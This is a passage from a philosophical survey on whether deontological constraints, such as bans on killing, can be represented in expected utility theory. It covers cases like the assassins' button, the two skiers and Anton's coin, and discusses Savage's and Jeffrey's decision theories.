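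Nair then gives a case that this view cannot easily handle. A and B have each hired three assassins, who will kill six different people in total. A and B each have a button that calls off some of the assassins, and the number called off depends on what both A and B do.

| | B leaves the button alone | B pushes the button |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the button alone | One murder each | A: three murders, B: none |
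| A pushes the button | A: none, B: three murders | Two murders each |

If A pushes the button, A commits one murder fewer and B commits two more, whether or not B pushes. A constraint therefore requires A to push, and for the same reason it requires B to push. A single ranking gives both verdicts only if it puts the outcome with two murders each at the top and the outcome with one murder each at the bottom. But everyone, including A and B, ought to prefer two murders in total to four. Nair concludes that the required ranking does not order outcomes by goodness. He relies on a principle he calls Unanimity, which says that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better.

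He also has a more general complaint. Someone could hold that we ought to do whatever has the lowest expected value, and we could use Oddie and Milne's method to find "values" that make this theory give all the right verdicts too. Punching John in the face, for instance, would have to be better than leaving him alone. But finding such values doesn't make the theory credible. The theorem shows what values would have to be like for a theory to be correct, and we still have to ask whether they are like that. So Oddie and Milne's numbers may be good enough for someone who only wants to use the mathematics of expected utility, but they won't satisfy anyone who hopes to show that constraints make the world better.

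### Representing the reasons as well

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, think that requiring a ranking of options is too restrictive and that a ranking explains too little. They borrow an example from Sen, in which it is impolite to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small pieces are left, you may take only the small one. No ranking of the pieces fits both verdicts, because the medium and small pieces must tie in the first case, but the small one must rank higher in the second. Even when a ranking exists, it doesn't explain why a permissible option ranks above an impermissible one.

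A moral theory can be represented by specifying which properties of options matter in each context and how sets of these properties weigh against each other. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. An option's properties may depend on the context, which includes the agent and the available options. For example, being the biggest piece of cake on offer can be a relevant property, even though it depends on the other pieces. A satisficing theory that permits any option with at least 0.8 times the total well-being of every alternative needs only one relevant property, which is meeting that threshold.

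Constraints are easy to represent. In a case from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to kill ten people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills the other one. Dietrich and List represent a strict prohibition on killing with two kinds of property: the number of deaths and whether the chooser kills. Options with fewer deaths rank higher, but any option on which the chooser kills ranks below any option on which the chooser doesn't. Jim must therefore refuse, and the captain, whose options are ranked by the same two kinds of property, must not kill the ten.

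Dietrich and List also prove a theorem, and its condition is much weaker than Brown's. They show that a theory has a representation of their kind if and only if it always satisfies the following condition. Suppose that for each current rival to an option, there is some context in which an option with the same properties as the first was permissible and an option with the same properties as the rival was available. Then the first option must be permissible now.

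How much the condition rules out depends on which properties we allow. If we allow "being option x in context K", every possible set of verdicts satisfies the condition, and the representation just lists the verdicts. Similarly, with ordinary rankings, we could include the context in each option's name, so that no option appears in two different choices. In Brown's example, w₁ with w₃ available would be a different option from w₁ with w₄ available. Dominance could then never fail, and we could rank every permissible option above every forbidden one. So the limits Brown found hold only if we keep the descriptions of the options fixed. Dietrich and List grant that such a redescription is always logically possible, but object that it is uninformative and takes us a long way from the choice as first described.

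Dietrich and List's approach can also distinguish theories with identical verdicts. Under ethical egoism, everyone should pursue their own interests. We can represent this by making Smith's welfare matter when Smith chooses and Jones's when Jones does, or by making one property, the chooser's welfare, matter in everyone's choices. The verdicts are the same, but on the first description people have different aims, and on the second they share one aim that refers to the chooser. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where different theories can explain the same observations.

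The relevant properties may not be the theory's reasons. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to tea because of its taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, we could predict the preference just as well by treating the colour of the cup as the only relevant property, though it is not a reason for the preference. Dietrich and List do not explain what makes a property relevant, and if they defined relevant properties as reasons, they could not then explain reasons in terms of relevant properties. In Jim's case we know which property to choose only because we already know why the deontologist objects to killing.

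### Dilemmas

An absolutist may hold that it is always wrong to violate a right, and also that people sometimes can't avoid violating one. Her theory then allows moral dilemmas, so it fails Brown's condition that there is always a permissible option. Peterson, responding to an earlier draft of Brown's paper, thinks that a ranking can accommodate dilemmas if it is cyclic or incomplete. In a cycle, x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x, so whichever option the agent chooses, another is better.

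This works only when there are at least three options. Peterson also mentions an agent who has to violate either her brother's rights or her sister's. Here each option would have to be better than the other, which makes no sense, so the ranking has to be incomplete instead. Neither option is better than the other and they aren't equally good, so neither is at least as good as every alternative.

Brown considers incomplete rankings and argues that consequentialists should permit an option whenever no alternative is better. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, meaning one that no other sight surpasses, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that neither the cathedral nor Stonehenge is at least as impressive as the other. Brown thinks you have no grounds for complaint, since no sight in Britain is more impressive than the one you saw. Similarly,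 if no alternative is better than violating the brother's rights, then violating them is one of the best options, and a consequentialist has to permit it. If there are finitely many options and the ranking is transitive, at least one option will always have no better alternative.

A further disadvantage of both of Peterson's proposals, for our purposes, is that ordinary utilities cannot represent them. If x has a higher number than y, and y than z, then x has a higher number than z, which rules out cycles. There can also be no gaps in the ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Peterson points out that lists of several numbers can represent incomplete rankings, but this is no longer the usual form of expected utility theory.

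Brian Talbot's *Why Impossible Options Are Better* suggests a different approach, which also compares the agent's options with ones she cannot take. If she has made two promises and can keep only one, keeping both would be better than anything she can actually do. We can then call an act wrong when any option, possible or not, ranks above it, so both of her available acts are wrong. The ranking remains complete and transitive, so utilities can represent it, and she can still use them to compare how bad it would be to break each promise. However, permissibility no longer means being the best of the available options, which was central to Brown's definition. We also need to limit which impossible options count. Otherwise Ana would act wrongly whenever she failed to save the five by wishing, and nearly every choice would be a dilemma.

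Dietrich and List describe an even more extreme dilemma, in which murder is the agent's only option and is still wrong. An ordinary ranking can't represent this verdict, because it ranks every option as at least as good as itself. Their framework can represent it, because it lets us deny that the properties of a murder ever weigh enough, even against themselves.

### From an order to a size

If a theory passes all of Brown's tests, at least for each agent separately, we get an ordinal ranking of worlds for Ana, which fixes the order of her utilities but not their spacing. Expected utility requires a cardinal scale, on which the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are also meaningful. Peterson criticizes other consequentializers for settling for an ordinal ranking. He points out that without a cardinal scale, we can't even distinguish a duty to do what will in fact have the best consequences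 from a duty to maximize expected utility.

It might seem that we could get the gaps from more verdicts about certainties. With the utilities we have been using, Ana may kill Ben for certain only if this saves at least a hundred people. This threshold seems to measure how bad the killing is by equating it with the value of a hundred lives.

If we multiply all the negative utilities by five and leave the others alone, the outcomes keep their order. Every verdict about certainties therefore stays the same, including the verdict that it takes a hundred lives to justify killing Ben. But the utility of saving the five and killing Ben drops from −950 to −4,750, so the expected utility of Ana's act becomes 50 − 4,800p. She may now act only if the risk is at most about 1%, whereas before she could accept 5%. Any other transformation that preserves the order would also preserve the verdicts about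 certainties. So we can't infer how large a risk of killing makes a rescue wrong from how many lives it takes to justify a killing.

Peterson instead tries to derive a cardinal scale from our uncertainty about which act is morally best, using a theorem by the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose that the probability that an act is the best of all the options equals the probability that it is the best in some smaller group, multiplied by the probability that the best option is in that group. Then each act can be assigned a positive utility so that its probability of being the best equals its share of the total utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of unit. The method can handle dilemmas and absolute prohibitions because Peterson assumes we are never completely certain of an act's moral status.

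But Peterson's scale measures how confident someone is that an act is wrong, not how wrong she thinks it is. He gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that she promised to return a library book today, and so 99% sure that she ought to return it. On his scale, returning the book has 99 times the utility of keeping it. If she is also 99% sure that she ought not to kill a certain person, refraining has 99 times the utility of killing. Yet she might think it acceptable to run quite a high risk of returning the book late but hardly any risk of killing someone.

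So we have to ask the deontologist about risks. Suppose her theory permits Ana to act at a 1% risk of killing Ben and forbids it at 10%. If refraining has utility 0 and a successful rescue has utility 50, then saving the five while killing Ben must have a utility of at least −4,950 and less than −450. Killing Ben therefore subtracts more than 500 and at most 5,000. Verdicts about risks between 1% and 10% would narrow this range. If she can name the exact risk at which her verdict changes, the range narrows to a single number, provided her other verdicts about risk satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

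She may instead say that Ana must not act at any risk above zero. Then no finite number is low enough. Peterson notes that Oddie and Milne's real-valued utilities exclude such a view, and that mathematicians have developed alternatives that give each outcome an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. We could put violations first on the list and lives saved second. But lives saved would then matter only when acts had exactly the same expected number of violations, so Ana would have to let a million people die to avoid the slightest additional risk to Ben.

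## Disvaluing actual violations or the risk of them

Up to now, a risk to Ben has counted against Ana's act only because she might kill him. If she acts and he turns out to be a mile away, the outcome has a utility of 50, just as it would if he had never been in danger. This is the simplest way to represent a constraint under risk, because only violations carry disutility. But many people think that Ana can wrong Ben by risking his life, even if he comes to no harm. They will want to lower the utility of the outcome in which he is unharmed as well. This is much harder to fit into expected utility theory without writing so much into the outcomes that the theory permits anything.

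### An absolute ban with finite numbers

If we count only violations, an absolute ban looks hard to represent. An infinite disutility paralyses the agent, and an ordered list with violations first forbids even the slightest additional risk. One remedy is to keep the list but ignore remote possibilities. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, suggests ignoring a state of the world if it is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for instance if the odds are below 1 to 99. The right threshold is the one that would do best, by the theory's own standards, if the agent always followed it. Lazar worries that rules of this kind depend on how finely we divide up the states. A 5% chance that Ben is in the way can be divided into fifty 0.1% chances, each that he is standing on a particular spot. If Ana may ignore each of these, she may ignore the whole 5%.

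Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory instead. They discuss saving a life when the alternative is to cure any number of mild headaches, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same idea to killing, and also credits it to Black's *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020). The idea is the cap on the value of saving lives that we met earlier. To make it exact, keep the cost of killing an innocent person at 1,000 and let saving n people be worth

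v(n) = 100(1 − 2^(−n/5))

The value v(n) approaches 100 but never reaches it, and every five additional people halve the remaining distance. Ana may act as long as the expected disvalue, 1,000p, is no more than v(n).

| People saved | Value of saving them | Highest permissible risk of killing Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 | 75 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 93.75 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 99.9999 | Just under 10% |

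With five people in danger, Ana's options still tie at 5%. Any other function that levels off below the disvalue of a killing would also give an absolute ban.

The drawback is that the value of saving someone depends on how many others are safe. The first person Ana saves adds 12.9 and the twentieth adds 0.9, though the twentieth has just as much to lose. This is difficult to avoid. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) shows that, under modest further assumptions, we can't compare two outcomes by looking only at the people whose lives differ between them if we hold that one good outweighs any amount of another.

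The cap also affects choices in which nobody risks killing anyone. If Ana can save twenty people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving a million, she should save the twenty, because the expected utility is 93.75 rather than 90. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that are cautious in this way "timid" and argue that their implications are often implausible. An absolutist could fairly reply that the utilities don't measure how much the lives matter, but Ana would still pass up the 90% chance of saving a million people.

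### One skier or two

Jackson and Smith's two-skier case is a good test of the capped utilities. Each skier will kill ten people unless you shoot him, and each has an independent 3% chance of being oblivious, in which case the ban forbids shooting him. Shooting a skier who means to kill carries no disvalue.

| Plan | Value of lives saved | Expected cost of killing an innocent skier | Expected utility |
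|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Shoot both | 93.75 | 60 | 33.75 |

Either shot alone is worth 45. After the first, the second adds only 18.75 in lives saved and still carries a disvalue of 30, so it is worth −11.25. You should therefore shoot one of two identical skiers and let the other kill ten people. The same is true whenever the chance that a skier is innocent is between 1.875% and 7.5%.

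This answers Jackson and Smith's objection to thresholds, because the pair gets the same verdict whether you judge it as a whole or shot by shot. But the ten people below the second skier have a serious complaint. They are in just as much danger as the ten below the first skier, and the second skier is no more likely to be innocent than the first, yet you let them die because you have already saved the first ten.

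Valuing each rescue afresh makes both shots worth 45, so you shoot both skiers, but it can also favour endangering more people than necessary. Suppose you could save the same twenty people by shooting either one skier or two, each with a 3% chance of being innocent. The single rescue is worth 93.75 − 30, or 63.75, while two rescues of ten are worth 90. On this approach you ought to endanger two people, although this saves nobody extra. Lee-Stronach describes the same problem with money. If the value of curing headaches levels off and the count restarts with every donation, giving $1,000 in instalments counts as doing more good than giving it all at once, even if it cures the same headaches.

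If the count never restarts, we have to decide whose rescues to include. If we include everybody's, the value of saving someone today depends on how many people others have saved throughout history. Lee-Stronach calls the equivalent result for headaches absurd. He suggests that earlier acts should count only if they served claims that compete with the same, more important claim, so the count restarts when a different person holds the more important claim. This seems to allow you to shoot both skiers, since you would wrong each of them separately, but I don't see that it removes the incentive to spread the risk over two people.

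### Small risks of a grave wrong

Without a cap, a deontologist has to make killing enormously costly. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, considers a theory that forbids you to violate a constraint even to save a million people. If every life counts equally, a violation must cost more than a million deaths, so a 1% chance of a violation costs more than ten thousand deaths. Now suppose that you can save ten thousand people by doing something that is probably fine, though a few morally sensitive people think that a constraint forbids it, and you give them a 1% chance of being right. The theory tells you to let the ten thousand die. Pruss finds this very implausible. (The doubt in his example is about morality and not about where Ben is standing, but the arithmetic is the same.)

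Capped utilities give the answer Pruss wants, because saving ten thousand people is worth nearly 100 and the 1% risk lowers expected utility by only 10. He has another case for people who don't value lives equally. A bomb has a 1% chance of going off and killing a million people, and the only way to disarm it has an independent 1% chance of violating a constraint. Pruss thinks that you should disarm it. But with our numbers, disarming the bomb raises expected utility by at most 1 (1% of 100) and lowers it by 10 (1% of 1,000). Changing the cap doesn't help, because an absolute ban requires the cap to be lower than the disutility of a killing.

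We have been assuming that the lives and the killing contribute separately to the utility of an outcome. Dropping this assumption would let us agree with Pruss, but we would then have to say, strangely, that a killing is worse when it saves a million people than when it saves nobody. The ban implies that killing someone to save the million is worse than letting the million die. If you should nevertheless disarm the bomb, then killing someone over a defective bomb has to be better than letting the million die. An absolutist who counts only violations would do better to reject Pruss's verdict about the bomb.

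Pruss himself guesses that constraints forbid us to set our will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life. On this view, someone sets their will against a life by doing what will very probably kill an innocent person, but not by running a small risk of killing one. If he is right, a small risk of killing differs from a killing in kind and not just in degree.

### Anton's coin

Multiplying also raises problems when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Lazar (2016), *Anton's Game*, describes a villain called Anton who will kill his captives unless you flip a coin. If it lands heads, he lets them go. If it lands tails, he kills someone else, and you have to decide whether to flip again. If you keep flipping until you get heads, the expected number of deaths is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one.

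Suppose there are just enough captives to justify one death, so you may start flipping. After tails, you face the same choice you faced at the beginning, since nothing you do will bring back the person Anton has killed. So if you were allowed to flip the first time, you are allowed to flip again, even after ten people have died.

Some philosophers who write about war think that we should set a limit on acceptable deaths in advance and stop once we have reached it. Here that would mean stopping after a single tails, which Lazar considers far too severe. Utilities can represent a compromise while still counting only actual deaths, because an outcome includes its history. If each additional death weighs more heavily than the one before, you may flip again after the first tails but not after the tenth.

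Lazar also asks whether there are independent reasons against imposing risks. If there are, they count against your first flip even if it lands heads and nobody is harmed.

### Wronging someone who comes to no harm

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* gives the example of Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. It rejects three recent arguments that such a risk harms Adam. But on many plausible views Beth still wrongs him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a deontologist might say that a reckless act that happens to hurt nobody is not equivalent, even afterwards, to an act that was certain to be harmless.

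Many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to risk, as Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, but anyone who tries to say what it involves runs into notorious puzzles. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Pedestrians generally benefit from a system that lets people drive sober, but it is hard to see how they benefit from one that lets people drive drunk. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson never explains what makes a risk part of such a system. Even so, the proposal accounts for the fairness of a practice, which can differ greatly even when the probability of death is the same.

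Suppose Ana wrongs Ben simply by endangering him, so that imposing a risk of p lowers the utility of every outcome by 200p, whether or not he is harmed. At a risk of 4%, the outcome in which she saves the five and Ben is unharmed falls from 50 to 42. The expected utility of her act is now 50 − 1,000p − 200p, or 50 − 1,200p. We could get the same result by raising the disutility of killing Ben to 1,200 and dropping the penalty for risk. The two theories differ on whether Ana owes Ben an apology when he survives, but they imply the same things about what she ought to do. This remains true if the penalty applies only to certain risks, such as those outside Hansson's equitable systems, because we could raise the disutility of the corresponding killings instead. Only a penalty that isn't proportional to the probability could produce verdicts that raising the disutility of killing could not.

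Lazar has a reason to think that some of the expected disutilities are out of proportion to the risk. He holds that a killing in war is objectively worse the more likely it was, when the soldier acted, that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk of wronging someone shows them more disrespect. Suppose, for simplicity, that the disutility of a killing is proportional to its probability at the time of the act. A certain killing still has a disutility of 1,000, but a killing that had a probability of 1% has a disutility of only 10. Since it happens only 1% of the time, its expected disutility is 0.1, a ten-thousandth of that of a certain killing.

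This would give Pruss what he wants without a cap. If a violation that is sure to happen is as bad as losing slightly more than a million lives, a 1% risk of one is as bad as losing slightly more than a hundred, so you should save the ten thousand. You should also disarm the bomb, since a 1% chance of saving a million people is worth ten thousand lives.

However, an agent can now reduce the expected disutility of a killing by dividing the risk into smaller ones. Suppose the agent could fire once at someone with a six-chambered gun that holds four bullets, or fire six such guns that hold one bullet each. In both cases the chance of killing the victim is about two in three. If the disutility of the killing is proportional to the risk taken in the shot that causes it, the expected disutility is 444 with the single shot and only 111 with the six guns. This difference does not excuse using six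 guns. We could assign disutility to the series as a whole, but then we need to know which acts belong to a series.

### Different acts instead of different probabilities

The example of the guns is adapted from *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017). Tenenbaum thinks that deontologists shouldn't multiply values by probabilities at all. Multiplication makes sense if you are trying to get as much of something as possible, as an investor tries to get the highest return, but on the theories he defends, a moral agent isn't trying to maximize anything. Moral rules apply to intentional acts, and a change in risk can change which act you are performing. He suggests that you must not kill, that you may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, and that you may impose trivial risks for small goods. So a high-speed car chase may be permissible to stop a murderer, but not to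 get an apology from a driver who cut you off.

These categories need not match the probabilities. Tenenbaum imagines being such a bad shot that he is less likely to kill someone by firing at him from ten metres away than by driving him home. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. Suppose instead that Tenenbaum has promised his wife to do something but can't remember what. Buying yogurt is slightly more likely than anything else to be what he promised, but still not very likely. It would be odd to say that he must buy yogurt because doing so has the highest expected value of promise-keeping.

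Tenenbaum also objects to the exact tipping points that expected utility requires. Suppose you want to shoot an attacker, but a bystander is running towards the line of fire, and the danger to her makes the shot wrong. Aiming a millimetre further away would slightly reduce the danger, but Tenenbaum doubts that such a small difference could ever make the shot permissible. Yet if we keep moving the aim, the shot must become permissible at some point, and he has to appeal to vagueness to explain how. A defender of expected utility could similarly treat the utilities as imprecise. Tenenbaum replies that this doesn't help on a standard account of vagueness, because each way of making the utilities precise would still produce a tipping point.

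The stakes are more of a problem for Tenenbaum. Suppose you charge children to pet your llama, and you know it doesn't spit. You may let Laura pet it, even though she hates it when llamas spit on her. Then you learn that llama saliva would leave her in agony for the rest of her life. It now seems wrong to let her near the llama, although your evidence about its habits hasn't changed. The obvious explanation is that there was always a small chance it would spit, and that this chance now matters more. Tenenbaum answers that when so much is at stake, you may no longer know that the llama won't spit, so you would be endangering a child for profit. This gives the right verdict, but it makes what you know depend on what would happen if you were wrong, which many philosophers of knowledge would dispute.

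For the two skiers, Tenenbaum replaces the 3% with a test of knowledge. You may shoot a skier if and only if you know that he means to kill, so there are no probabilities to add up. But a 3% doubt might well deprive you of that knowledge, and then you would have to let all twenty people die. In a long war, a soldier might also know of each target that he is a culpable aggressor and yet be nearly certain to make a mistake eventually, so combined risks are still a problem.

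Tenenbaum responds that a series of acts can itself be an act, with its own rules. He sometimes takes his dog to work, although an unidentified colleague has a dangerous allergy that would be triggered only if the colleague and the dog were stuck in a lift together. The risk is minimal and he does nothing wrong. If he then becomes the lift operator and takes the dog up and down all day, he is doing something different, which is wrong, even though no single ride is riskier than before. Utilities that add up can't give this result, because if one ride has a positive expected utility, a thousand such rides have a thousand times as much. Capped utilities can make the later rides wrong, as they do the second shot at the skiers, but Tenenbaum claims that the series may be wrong even if every ride in it is permissible.

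Seth Lazar prefers a general formula over different rules for different kinds of act mainly because we often don't know which kind we are performing. If one rule covers helping people and another covers harming them, neither determines what we should do when an act, like Ana's, might turn out to be either.

### Writing the whole prospect into the outcome

Expected utility theory assumes that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was or on what else might have happened. So if the two possible outcomes of Ana's act stay the same, its expected utility must fall in a straight line as p rises. Disvaluing a risk out of proportion to its probability conflicts with this assumption. If saving the five without hurting Ben is worth 50 when he was never in danger but 42 when he was, that outcome can't be assigned a single utility.

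The obvious way to avoid this problem is to distinguish two outcomes. The five survive in both, but in one Ana endangered nobody and in the other she exposed Ben to a 4% risk. Outcomes already include Ana's act, and exposing Ben to a risk seems to be part of what she did.

If we are allowed to do this, we can go much further. Let L be a prospect whose outcomes are described in the ordinary way, and let V be any function that gives a number to each prospect. Now replace every outcome o in L with the more detailed outcome (o, L), in which o happens and the agent chose L. Give all of these the same utility:

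u(o, L) = V(L)

The expected utility of choosing L is then

Σ P(o) × u(o, L) = V(L) × Σ P(o) = V(L)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So whatever V is, an agent who follows it maximizes expected utility.

A theory could permit Ana to act at a risk of 1% or 4% but forbid it at 2.5%, for no reason. We can set V to 1 for acting when the theory permits it, −1 for acting when the theory forbids it, and 0 for refraining. The outcome in which she kills Ben at a 4% risk then has a utility of 1, while the outcome in which she acts at a 2.5% risk and everybody survives has a utility of −1. These verdicts maximize expected utility even though they are absurd.

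We also can no longer learn anything from the utilities. At a 4% risk, our original numbers gave Ana's act an expected utility of 0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × (−950), which is 10. The construction gets the same expected utility by giving both outcomes a utility of 10. Usually we could decide between these assignments by looking at Ana's verdicts at other risks, where the same outcomes have different probabilities. But an outcome whose description includes a 4% risk appears only in prospects with a 4% risk. Any pair of utilities with the right weighted average will do, so we can no longer use the theory to work out how bad it is for Ana to kill Ben. Tenenbaum makes the related complaint that if values are relative to the choice situation, acts differ from one situation to the next, so we can no longer multiply the value of the same act by different risks.

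This also weakens one of Lazar's arguments for weighting reasons in proportion to their probability. He observes that changing a utility can produce any verdict that changing the weight given to a probability can. He concludes that we should change the weights only for reasons to do with evidence or belief, and put moral considerations such as disrespect into the utilities. That division is sensible, but if the utilities may depend on the whole prospect, no verdict could count against proportional weighting, so accepting it commits a deontologist to very little.

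A more modest option is to record only the morally relevant feature of the prospect. Suppose that Ana wrongs Ben by exposing him to any risk above 1%, and that this reduces utility by a fixed 15, in addition to the 1,000 for killing him. Above 1%, the expected utility of saving the five is 35 − 1,000p, so her options tie at 3.5% instead of 5%. If she could save ten people, worth 75, they would tie at 6%. These utilities still constrain judgments about different risks, because the same outcome, in which Ana endangers Ben but doesn't kill him, can occur at a 2% risk or a 20% risk. A deontologist who accepted the first tie but put the second at 9% would have to change the utilities.

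The flat charge creates a sudden jump at 1%, the sort of precise boundary Tenenbaum objects to. It also needs a principle that lets us record that Ana endangered Ben but stops us from recording the entire prospect. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory may offer another route, since it allows an agent to value chances directly.

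## Where acts fit in Savage's and Jeffrey's decision theories

So far we have put Ana's act into the outcome and then applied the expected utility formula. The representation theorems behind the formula restrict what an outcome can be more than the formula itself does. Each theorem assumes preferences over a particular collection of options. In the best-known theorem, by the statistician Leonard Savage, that collection includes options that become impossible once outcomes include acts. Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need those options, but it determines the probabilities and utilities less exactly, and it can recommend an act merely because doing it would be good news.

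### Savage's functions

In Savage's 1954 theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, which means that it assigns one consequence to each state. A consequence settles everything that matters to the agent. Ana's case has three:

- K: the five survive and Ana kills Ben by her act.
- R: the five survive and Ana kills nobody.
- D: Ana refrains and the five die.

| Function | Ben is in the way | Ben is out of the way |
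|---|---|---|
| Ana acts | K | R |
| Ana refrains | D | D |
| Constant killing | K | K |
| Constant safe rescue | R | R |
| Reversed rescue | R | K |

Savage assumes that the agent can rank every function from states to consequences, including functions that don't match anything she could do. With three consequences and two states there are nine functions, and Ana can choose two of them. The last three rows show some of the others. A constant act is a function that gives the same consequence in every state. Refraining is one, but Savage needs one for every consequence.

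His main conditions on the ranking are these:

- The ranking is complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, the preference between them depends only on the remaining states. This is the sure-thing principle.
- If one constant act is better than another, then replacing the worse consequence with the better one is an improvement in any set of states that the agent doesn't rule out.
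- If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, she would still rather do so if the prizes were different.

The remaining conditions are more technical. For instance, the agent must prefer some outcomes to others, and it must be possible to divide the states finely. If Ana's preferences meet all the conditions, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, and her utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

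The proof relies on the additional functions. We find out whether Ana thinks Ben is more likely to be out of the way than in it by asking her to compare two bets. The first gives R if he is out of the way and D if he is in it, and the second swaps the prizes. If she prefers the first, she thinks he is more likely to be out of the way. By the condition about prizes, we must get the same answer if we use D as the better prize and K as the worse one. But in one of those bets, Ana kills Ben when he is out of the way.

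### Impossible acts

K can't be a consequence of refraining, because K includes Ana's acting. It also can't be a consequence of her act when Ben is a mile away, because the act harms him only if he is in the way. We can't even imagine Ana refraining and thereby killing Ben by acting, so constant killing isn't just beyond her means. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a milder example, a function that assigns fine weather tomorrow to a coin's landing heads. No coin toss could bring about fine weather, but we can imagine one that did.

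Fewer functions remain possible as we write more of the act into the consequences. If every consequence names the exact act that led to it, any function that combines consequences of different acts is contradictory, and only Ana's two real options are left. These options have no consequence in common, so the sure-thing principle never applies to them directly. It can restrict her real choices only through her preferences among impossible acts, which no choice could reveal.

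Someone might reply that we can have preferences about options we could never face. Dreier has defended such preferences. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, compares them to thought experiments, and accepts that they are sometimes evidence that a person's ordinary choices are rational, but denies that they are enough to justify those choices. Some of the nine functions work well as thought experiments. We can imagine that Ana's act is safe even with Ben in the way, or, at a stretch, that it kills him wherever he is. The contradictory functions are harder to defend, especially if Ana's preferences come from a moral theory's verdicts. The theory may have no verdict about an act that is also a refusal to act, and then the ranking is incomplete.

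Another reply is to leave the impossible acts out. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) shows that if we want utilities only for finite gambles, we don't need a constant act for every consequence. Two are enough, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them. Refraining already gives Ana one, and we can add a safe rescue as the other. If we then allow only functions that follow one of three acts (acting, refraining or the safe rescue) in some states and another in the rest, K never occurs in a state where Ben is out of the way, which removes some of the contradictions. But we still have functions on which Ana acts if Ben is in the way and refrains if he isn't, though she can't tell which is the case. *A Note on States and Acts* discusses three approaches to incoherent acts and finds that each limits what we can learn about people's beliefs from their choices.

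We could also let the utility of a consequence depend on the state or the act. We then needn't ask how bad it would be for Ana to kill Ben in a state where she couldn't. However, her preferences no longer determine her probabilities. Suppose the risk of killing Ben is 1%, and the utilities are −950 for killing him and 50 for a safe rescue. The killing then contributes −9.5 to the expected utility of acting, and the safe rescue contributes 49.5. These contributions are the same if the risk is 10% and the utilities are −95 and 55. In general, expected utilities don't change if we multiply each state's probability by a positive number and divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. So we can't tell from Ana's choices whether she thinks that killing Ben is very bad and unlikely, or a tenth as bad and ten times as likely.

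This is a serious loss for anyone who wants to discover what Ana believes. It matters less to a deontologist who wants to know what Ana should do, because we can often get the probabilities from the evidence. If we know the risk is 1%, and refraining has a utility of 0 in both states, her preferences fix the other utilities once we choose a unit.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey's theory has no separate category of consequences. Acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has a probability and a desirability for each. Her own future acts are included, such as "I will pick up the pen", an example from *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. The desirability of an act A is

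V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

where exactly one of the states S is true, and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that A is true. At a risk of 1%,

V(Ana acts) = 0.01 × (−950) + 0.99 × 50 = 40

The total is the same as before, but we no longer need to consider what it would be like for her to kill Ben by refraining. Killing him by refraining is a contradiction, and contradictions have no desirability in Jeffrey's theory.

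Jeffrey's theory also lets us be less careful about how we describe outcomes. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. As Broome points out, the swimmer might get cramp or even drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. "Ana acts and the five survive" has the same defect, because it doesn't settle whether she kills Ben. In Jeffrey's theory we can still give it a desirability of 40. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, note that Jeffrey's formula gives the same recommendation however we divide up the possibilities, whereas Savage's theory may recommend different acts if we describe the problem differently.

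The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. Besides a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of propositions, he requires two conditions:

- Averaging: suppose A and B can't both be true. If A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks between them. If they are equally good, "A or B" is just as good as each of them.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally good and can't both be true. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", for some C that is incompatible with both and not equally good, then the same holds when we replace C with any other proposition that is incompatible with both.

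Averaging requires "Ana acts" to rank between "Ana acts and kills Ben" and "Ana acts and kills nobody", since "Ana acts" is true exactly when one of the other two is. Impartiality tests whether two propositions are equally probable. Let A be a safe rescue in the morning, B a safe rescue in the afternoon, and C Ana's killing Ben. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C" to result in a safe rescue, so "A or C" is better. If "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good, A and B must be equally probable, and this can't depend on which C we choose. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation presupposes expected utility, but he says the same of Savage's condition about prizes.

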